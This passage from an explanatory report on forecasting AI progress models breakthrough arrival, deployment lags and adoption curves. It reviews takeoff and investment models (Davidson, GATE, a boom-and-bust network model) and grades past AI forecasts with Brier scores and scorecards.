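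Forecasters can add medians this way only if just one term is random. If the lag also follows an exponential distribution, with the same five-year median, the median total rises to 15.9 years, because an unusually long lag adds more time than an unusually short one saves.

The expected adoption rate at a given date is an average over all possible arrival dates. If λ is the arrival rate and F(u) the adoption rate u years after launch, the average at time t is

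$$A(t)=\int_0^{t-L}\lambda e^{-\lambda s}\,F(t-L-s)\,ds$$

| Years from now | Adoption if the breakthrough arrives at the median date | Average over all arrival dates | Chance that adoption has reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| 15 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% | 84% |

The average adoption curve climbs more slowly than adoption does in any single future, because it mixes futures where the invention arrives early with futures where it arrives late. The actual path is more likely to be a long wait followed by a fairly quick rise than the gradual spread the average shows.

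A newer method could also replace the one in the forecast. At 0.2 breakthroughs a year, there is an 88 percent chance that another arrives during the 10.7 years of development and adoption. The calculation therefore works better for a category, such as "AI that learns while in use", than for a particular design.

### A shorter lag and delivery by update

A five-year lag may be too long for a method that developers can add to existing products. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, reports that these agents went from promising tools in research papers to practical products within a year. But they rely on language models, which had already been in development for a long time. A one-year lag is plausible for a similar method, but less so for one that needs new hardware or data.

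Existing products can also shorten adoption. If a company updates its chatbot to include the method, users don't have to discover or install anything. The table is based on the assumption that an update reaches half of the product's users in six months.

| Case | Median wait | Lag | Adoption | Median total | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5 | 5 | 5.7 | 14.2 years | 11.3 to 22.3 |
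| One-year lag | 3.5 | 1 | 5.7 | 10.2 years | 7.3 to 18.3 |
| Five-year lag, delivery by update | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.0 years | 6.0 to 17.0 |
| One-year lag, delivery by update | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 years | 2.0 to 13.0 |

In the original example, adoption is the largest term. With a short lag and delivery by update, the wait for the invention makes up 70 percent of the median. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 11 years in every row, so faster delivery makes the forecast date earlier but no more certain.

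The arrival rate also has the largest effect on the median. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 a year, the rate for breakthroughs as large as deep learning or the Transformer, adds 10.4 years to the original total. Lowering the adoption rate from 0.8 to 0.51, the rate for US firms, adds 3.3 years. The arrival rate depends on how a forecaster defines a breakthrough, so that definition can change the forecast more than the choice of adoption rate does.

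The update cases count half of a product's existing users, who may be a small share of all possible users. People may also have access without using it, as happened with the thinking models.

### The case for slow adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the stages after deployment stay slow because organisations have to change how they work, regulators and insurers require evidence of safety, and much of the knowledge needed to do a job is tacit, learned by practice and never written down. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI can do. The remaining delays often come from regulation or coordination between institutions, and a more capable model doesn't remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

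They also question the familiar chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix launched as a paid service with a small catalogue. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise their work. ChatGPT's growth to 1.2 billion weekly users weakens the suggestion that it mostly attracted curious people, but not the point about work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares the 40 percent of US adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours that it assisted. He puts the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers were 25 percent more productive in the hours when they used it.

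In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did then. This suggests that a tool can spread through a profession without replacing the people in it. It is poor evidence of slow adoption, because the clinic adopted the technology readily.

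The best-known historical parallel is factory electrification. American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power at the turn of the century. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large productivity gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

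Going from 5 to 50 percent in 20 years corresponds to a logistic growth rate of about 0.15 a year. At that rate, adoption alone would take 31 years in the original example. US firms have adopted AI more than three times as fast, but many of them may be at the stage of early electrified factories, which replaced the steam engine with a single large motor and kept the rest of the factory as it was.

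Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity can fall during such a reorganisation. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. Its output falls by 10 percent, and so does its measured productivity, because national accounts mostly don't count the new procedures as output. If the redesign later lets all 100 workers produce 20 percent more than before, measured productivity rises above its starting point. Plotted over time, the dip and later rise form a J.

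The J-curve explains how a useful technology can be absent from the productivity figures for years. Because a useless technology would be absent too, the J-curve helps a forecaster only when it comes with a stated date by which the gains should appear, or with direct evidence that firms are making the investments it assumes.

### The case for faster adaptation

One objection to these parallels is that they assume AI is comparable to electricity and computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's impacts may be gradual only at first, so a gradual start doesn't show continuity with past technologies. The objection is valid, but it doesn't provide a faster rate to replace the historical one.

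A stronger argument is that a software company can give a new model to its customers overnight, whereas factories had to buy motors and sometimes put up new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deployment is now almost instantaneous and say this probably makes diffusion slightly faster. But they think adoption feels faster than it is, because people now have to decide at once whether to use each new capability. People who went online in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet while prices fell.

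AI might also do some of the adaptation itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable agent could connect old databases, rewrite procedures or train staff. Tacit knowledge would still be a barrier until the agent had worked alongside people for some time, and the agent could not grant itself legal permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement doesn't overcome limits outside the AI system, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it. That judgement looks less secure after the companies' 2026 figures on automated research.

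### From more code to more software

Software development should adapt to AI quickly, since programmers adopted it early and face few legal barriers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoided a control group that might also have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

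They distinguish autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three. A commit is a recorded set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main project, and a release is a finished version.

| Output per developer | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
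|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people, who still have to review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an illustrative assumption, output is

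$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is what AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount of X adds almost nothing more. Doubling H as well would double output, so automating the review stage could release most of the gain that is now held up there.

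Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20 percent. Together these account for the whole 30 percent increase, which suggests that autonomous agents, the newest tools, had so far contributed little to releases. They did take the increase in commits from 140 to 180 percent.

Public use lagged further behind. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the benefit. Because the comparison is observational, some developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to work harder, although the two groups' trends did not differ beforehand.

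A study with broader coverage found a much smaller effect on output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. The accompanying dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the resulting increase in quarterly code contributions at 3.6 percent. The 180 percent figure describes people who adopted all three generations of tools, so the two results are compatible. Both studies are reasons for a forecast of economic effects to include another delay after adoption reaches 50 percent.

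### How adoption pays for research

So far the forecast runs only from invention to use. Use also affects invention, because customers' payments help pay for the computers and researchers needed for the next round of work. Investors can supply the money earlier if they expect customers to come, so research may speed up before revenue grows.

If revenue lets laboratories double their research computation every year, and the arrival rate of breakthroughs grows with the square root of that computation, the rate rises by 41 percent a year. With a starting rate of 0.2 a year, the median wait falls from 3.5 years to 2.3. This takes only 1.2 years off the 14-year total, because the money doesn't shorten the later stages in this example. The saving would be smaller if breakthroughs became harder to find. The money must also come from existing products, because a method can't generate revenue before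 it is invented.

Serving customers uses some of the computers that research needs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a company's computation among customers, research to improve capability, and safety research. In its model, installed computation doubles every six months, and the pace of progress at a given capability depends on the square root of the computation used for capability research. As AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in every scientific field, it also makes research ten times as productive. With half the computation in capability research and 5 percent in safety, this transition takes 18 months.

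Under these equations, moving ten percentage points of computation from customers to research shortens the 18 months to 17 but cuts service to customers by more than a fifth. Doubling total computation with the same shares shortens the 18 months to 14.4. A company therefore gains more from customers who finance new computers than from moving existing computers from customers to research, if chips and electricity are available to buy.

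### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the loop between research, automation and investment into one model. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. The measure of progress is effective compute, the computation in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

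$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software efficiency}\times\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}}\times\text{dollars spent}$$

His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. In a simple calculation where AI doesn't speed up progress, effective compute grew about threefold a year and closed this gap in eight years. Adding bottlenecks in research and investment lengthened this to 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy shortened it to five.

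Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years. Its median date for full automation is 2045, while Davidson's report gives 2043. These differences are small compared with the spread of either set of results.

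The model assumes that AI reaches that point by improving and scaling up current methods. It represents a new algorithm only as a gain in software efficiency, so it can't account for a method that makes a previously impossible task possible. In the simple calculation, a tenfold gain in efficiency reduces the eight years to six.

Deployment delays are also mostly outside the model. Davidson counts a task as one that AI could "readily" automate if a firm could profitably automate it within a year of making this a priority, whether or not any firm does. In a companion article, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he expected the rise in capability to take about three years, but actual use to take about ten to go from 20 percent to over 95 percent of economic tasks, provided that AI stays under human control. On a logistic curve, those ten years imply a growth rate of 0.43,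 close to the 0.51 from the survey of US firms. He expected AI companies to automate their own research with less delay, so AI could speed up invention substantially while the rest of the economy was still adapting.

### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, represents the same loop in more economic detail. Investment buys computers and research, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and automated tasks raise economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Software and hardware efficiency each follow the idea production function, with research spending as the effort input. Better software immediately improves every computer, including those firms already own, while better hardware affects only new purchases.

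In *GATE*, using more computation to run a model can also make up for a smaller training run. In its example, using 100 times as much computation to run a model is equivalent to making the training run ten times larger. This substitution has limits, and some tasks still require a larger model.

| | Davidson's model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Research | People, equipment and AI improve hardware and software | Research spending improves hardware and software |
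| Automation | Depends on effective compute and on enough computers to run the AI | Depends on computation for training and for use |
| Investment | Grows, and speeds up once people notice AI's economic potential | A central planner chooses it to maximise the value of consumption over time |
| New methods | Only as gains in software efficiency | Only as gains in software efficiency |
| Omissions | Training data and most delays in deployment | Training data, competition between companies, and AI's effect on other research |

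The planner in GATE invests before the returns arrive, as real companies do, but it has no rivals. Epoch acknowledges that the model therefore can't show how competition would change spending or the timing of releases. GATE does limit how fast computers can be built up, because chip production gets steeply more expensive as it speeds up. But it has no period of retraining for workers who lose tasks to AI, who either move to other work without friction or leave the labour force for good.

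Epoch also acknowledges that its single measure of effective compute combines inventions that reduce the compute needed for existing tasks with those that make new tasks possible. Important thresholds could therefore arrive earlier or later than GATE predicts. Epoch kept the single measure because nobody understands how the two kinds of progress are related well enough to model them separately. An optional part of GATE lets investors change their beliefs after surprising progress, which helps in studying the reaction to a breakthrough but doesn't predict when one will happen.

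*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises Davidson's model because its results depend mostly on uncertain inputs, especially the rate and limit of research automation. It adds that nobody has systematically replicated the model or tried to break it. Both models are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for producing a date. As with capability trends, forecasters have to account separately for the chance that a necessary breakthrough is missing.

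### Booms and busts

In both models, more investment generally brings faster progress. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a model in which investment can also overshoot and collapse. An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest fall sharply, as happened in the 1980s after the first commercial boom in AI.

They treat each technology as a point in a network, connected to the technologies most closely related to it. Demand for technology i, written y<sub>i</sub>, grows logistically towards a ceiling u<sub>i</sub>, and the ceiling can rise:

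$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\sigma\max\left(0,\;\sum_{k}y_k-y_i\right)$$

The sum is over the neighbouring technologies. When their combined demand exceeds the technology's own, the technology's ceiling rises at a speed set by the diffusion rate, σ. "Diffusion" here means that growth in one technology creates room for another to grow, as better chips did for language models, rather than that users copy each other.

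Supply and investment complete the model. Investment rises at a rate α when supply meets demand, and later increases supply. The new supply then uses up demand, investment falls, and demand recovers. In a single market with the paper's baseline values, supply dies out if α is below 0.001 and settles at a steady level if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005. Above that, the market cycles indefinitely.

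Connecting ten technologies makes the system less stable. When α is 0.001, the network stabilizes at a σ of 0.001 but goes through irregular booms and busts at a σ of 0.005. Each boom tends to be larger than the last because the ceilings never fall, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Two simulations that start almost identically diverge, so even a perfect version of the model couldn't predict the timing of a distant crash. Networks dominated by a few highly connected technologies become unstable at lower values of α and σ.

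Roman and Bertolotti compare the result with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. The curves look alike, but the model's values are illustrative and do not come from AI spending or sales. The paper does not show whether AI is above or below the threshold, and many other models could produce a boom followed by a crash.

Their policy advice also does not quite fit their results. They recommend less investment and more diffusion, for example through open standards. More diffusion does prolong growth in their simplest model, which leaves out supply and investment, but in the full model, raising σ alone is enough to turn a steady market chaotic. They suggest that open standards could still help by spreading connections more evenly, but that would change the shape of the network, which has a separate effect from raising σ.

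A forecaster can use the idea without relying on the model's numbers by including a scenario in which the flow of money reverses. If a crash cut research computation to a quarter of its present level, the square-root rule would halve the arrival rate to 0.1 a year. The median wait for a breakthrough would double to 6.9 years, and the 14-year total in the original example would rise to almost 18, even if adoption took no longer than before.

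## Scoring past forecasts

A forecast that adds up the wait for an invention, the lag to a product and the time for adoption can give the right total by accident. Suppose a forecaster expects the three stages to take four, five and five years, and they actually take nine, one and four. The total is 14 years, as predicted, but every stage was misjudged. A useful record therefore has separate scores for invention, capability and diffusion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has graded his own predictions every January since he made them in 2018, makes a similar distinction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He writes that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and that many people assume the speeds are the same.

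### Events, judges and the Brier score

For a forecast to be scored, the forecaster has to write down the event, the deadline and the judge beforehand. "Another breakthrough by 2031" is too vague, because people will disagree about whether one has happened. The forecaster could instead predict that by the end of 2031, more than half of the papers at a named conference will use a method first published after 2026.

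A panel can also judge whether a forecast came true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question about AGI is whether more than half of the institute's own panel will agree that AGI exists under a written definition. This gives a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

For forecasts stated as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between each probability p and its outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

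$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people that asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk rating in each of four categories during 2025.

| Risk category | Median forecast that the rating would rise | Outcome | Squared error |
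|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than a forecast of 50 percent on every question would have scored. The fourth question can't be scored because it was about OpenAI and relied on OpenAI's own persuasion ratings, which the company stopped producing.

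Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate under this rule. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on p, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes.

### Why a few breakthroughs prove little

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. The models fitted to Lu and colleagues' three breakthroughs gave probabilities from 46 to 72 percent for another within five years. If one happens in that time, the 72 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.08 and the 46 percent forecast gets 0.29, where lower is better. If none happens, they score 0.52 and 0.21. A single outcome therefore makes one forecast look much better than the other, regardless of which model is right.

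Telling the two apart with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction would take roughly 36 independent five-year periods, or 180 years, so nobody can establish calibration on large breakthroughs within a career.

Forecasts of smaller events have longer track records. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions, has graded 69 of them from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The full-hit rate is 48 percent (95 percent interval about 36 to 60 percent). Whether that is good calibration depends on how confident the forecasters were, since it would fit a forecaster who gave each prediction an even chance but not one who was 90 percent sure of each.

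The rate also depends on how hard the questions were. One remedy is to give different groups the same questions, as Metaculus does with people and AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests interpreting an absolute score by comparing it with the scores of familiar groups, such as the general public.

### Brooks and the next big thing

On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and had probably published papers about it. In January 2024 he graded the prediction as correct, because large language models had become the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper, on the Transformer, dated from 2017. He had not foreseen the method. A year before grading the prediction, he had guessed it would be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines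 neural networks with explicit rules. He now says he was lucky to get the date right.

The blog New Savanna (2022) quoted the years in March 2022, well before the outcome. The event was less well defined. In the quoted passage, Brooks describes something that would replace deep learning as the field's hot topic. Language models are deep learning networks, so a strict judge could say that the successor has yet to appear.

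The prediction is also only partly about invention. The Transformer and chatbots trained with human feedback both existed before his forecast window opened, and only the general agreement came in 2023. He correctly predicted when an existing method would come to dominate attention, which is closer to predicting diffusion.

The prediction was still fairly hard to get right. At a constant rate of 0.2 events a year, the chance that the first event after January 2018 falls between 2023 and 2027 is e<sup>−1</sup> − e<sup>−2</sup>, or 23 percent. But many people make such predictions, and some will be right by luck.

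Many of Brooks's other predictions give only an earliest date. Such a prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon, so a forecaster can always pass by naming an early enough year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven predictions before their dates arrived. He counted himself right that no robot would carry packages from a van into a house before 2028, but admitted that the real date is much later than he had expected. The grade is correct under his rules, but it doesn't reflect that he was too optimistic.

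He also changed a criterion. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028, and originally meant cars with no human help. He now accepts cars that a remote operator can direct. This makes his prediction more likely to be wrong, but it also means he graded a different prediction from the one he made.

### Capability forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a late-2025 survey that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed,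 GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

The forecast was about five years too slow, but the difference was only about three problems. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two.

In spring 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median was already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above METR's result, with more than seven months of the year left.

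The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means the horizon doubles about every seven months, but the median expert gave 2030 for a horizon of eight hours, which implies that after 2026 it takes two and a half to more than three years to double. A forecaster can find such inconsistencies before the outcome is known.

The 421 people in the 2025 survey did better. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, much sooner than most people expected.

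| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |

They were close on two measures, too low on two and too high on one.

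*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, was even more aggressive. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

The ratio depends on how the graders combine the items. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, largely because seven of them concern computation. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the same post that raised the estimate to about 75 percent. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave 70 to 90 percent, after the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the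 one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. Dropping old predictions may be reasonable for judging current speed, but it makes the new figure a poor measure of the original scenario's accuracy.

These choices affect the forecast. The scenario puts the rise from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by 0.65 moves the rise to between late 2027 and mid-2029, while dividing by 0.9 puts it between early 2027 and spring 2028.

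### Adoption and revenue

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI first projected, which puts the projected date around the end of 2025. It had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it was less than 20 percent short by then. When growth is slow, a small error in the predicted level produces a large error in the predicted date, and a forecaster should record both.

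An independent forecast, by contrast, was too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the result was 5.7 percent. US firms' six-month forecast of their own use in the winter of 2025–26 was much closer.

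The revenue forecasts were further off. The 2025 survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was \$16 billion, but the actual figure was \$30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of \$4.7 billion when the true one was about \$6.4 billion. Even so, tripling the correct figure would have given only \$19.2 billion.

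The spread of techniques can surprise forecasters too. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the 2024 predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead. The scorecard marks this wrong, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It also finds that AI revenue, which most forecasters underestimated, fell well short of his sketch.

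### Why forecasters move their dates

A forecaster who changes a date has not necessarily made a mistake. If breakthroughs happen at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, the median date for the next one is mid-2030 as of the start of 2027. If 2027 passes without a breakthrough, the median moves to mid-2031, even though the model has not changed.

The chance of an event by a fixed date is easier to check. In the same model, the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2031 is 63 percent at the start of 2027. There is an 18 percent chance that one arrives during 2027, raising the figure to 100 percent, and an 82 percent chance that none does, lowering it to 55 percent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is still 63 percent. A good forecaster's probabilities can therefore move a long way, but their expected change should be zero. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests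 that the forecaster reacts too slowly to evidence.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025, and then his median for an AI system that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Ajeya Cotra's median for AGI moved from the 2050s in her 2020 report to 2040 two years later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her assumptions held up well but that the original date now looks about twenty years too late compared with newer forecasts. AGI in her sense has not arrived, so the original date could still turn out to be right.

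Group medians can also move because the group changes. Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who takes part, so its dates can shift when different people join. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by comparing answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest given how far capability forecasts fell behind in those nine months.

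Dates forecast under different conditions are not comparable. The institute's median years for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups consider 80 percent likely. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent some years later. Similarly, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also forecast dates assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a late arrival will not count as a miss for those forecasts.

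### Which way the errors run

The direction of the bias depends on who picks the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. These tend to be bold claims, which attract more attention but fail more often. By August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had settled, and only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too optimistic, including Hinton's about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

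Pessimists have also made memorable mistakes. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) rightly counted Hinton's forecast as a failure, but AI capabilities have risen steeply since it was published. Todd reviewed forecasts from panels and prominent individuals and found that almost everyone except AI company leaders had expected slower progress than occurred. His most extreme example is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a result in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it.

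Grading forecasts early also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast that systems will score 14 percent by the end of 2026 is shown to be too low as soon as one scores 33 percent, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. A review written in October 2026 will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high. The institute's questions are still better evidence than a list of famous claims, because it chose them before anyone knew the answers.

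With those allowances, broad panels have probably underestimated progress on AI benchmarks since 2025, while the most enthusiastic forecasters have been nearly right or have somewhat overestimated it. But the many misses may be little more than one mistake repeated across benchmarks. Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on several benchmarks at once. The adoption forecasts don't consistently err in one direction, and Brooks's single success is too little evidence to measure bias in forecasts of invention.
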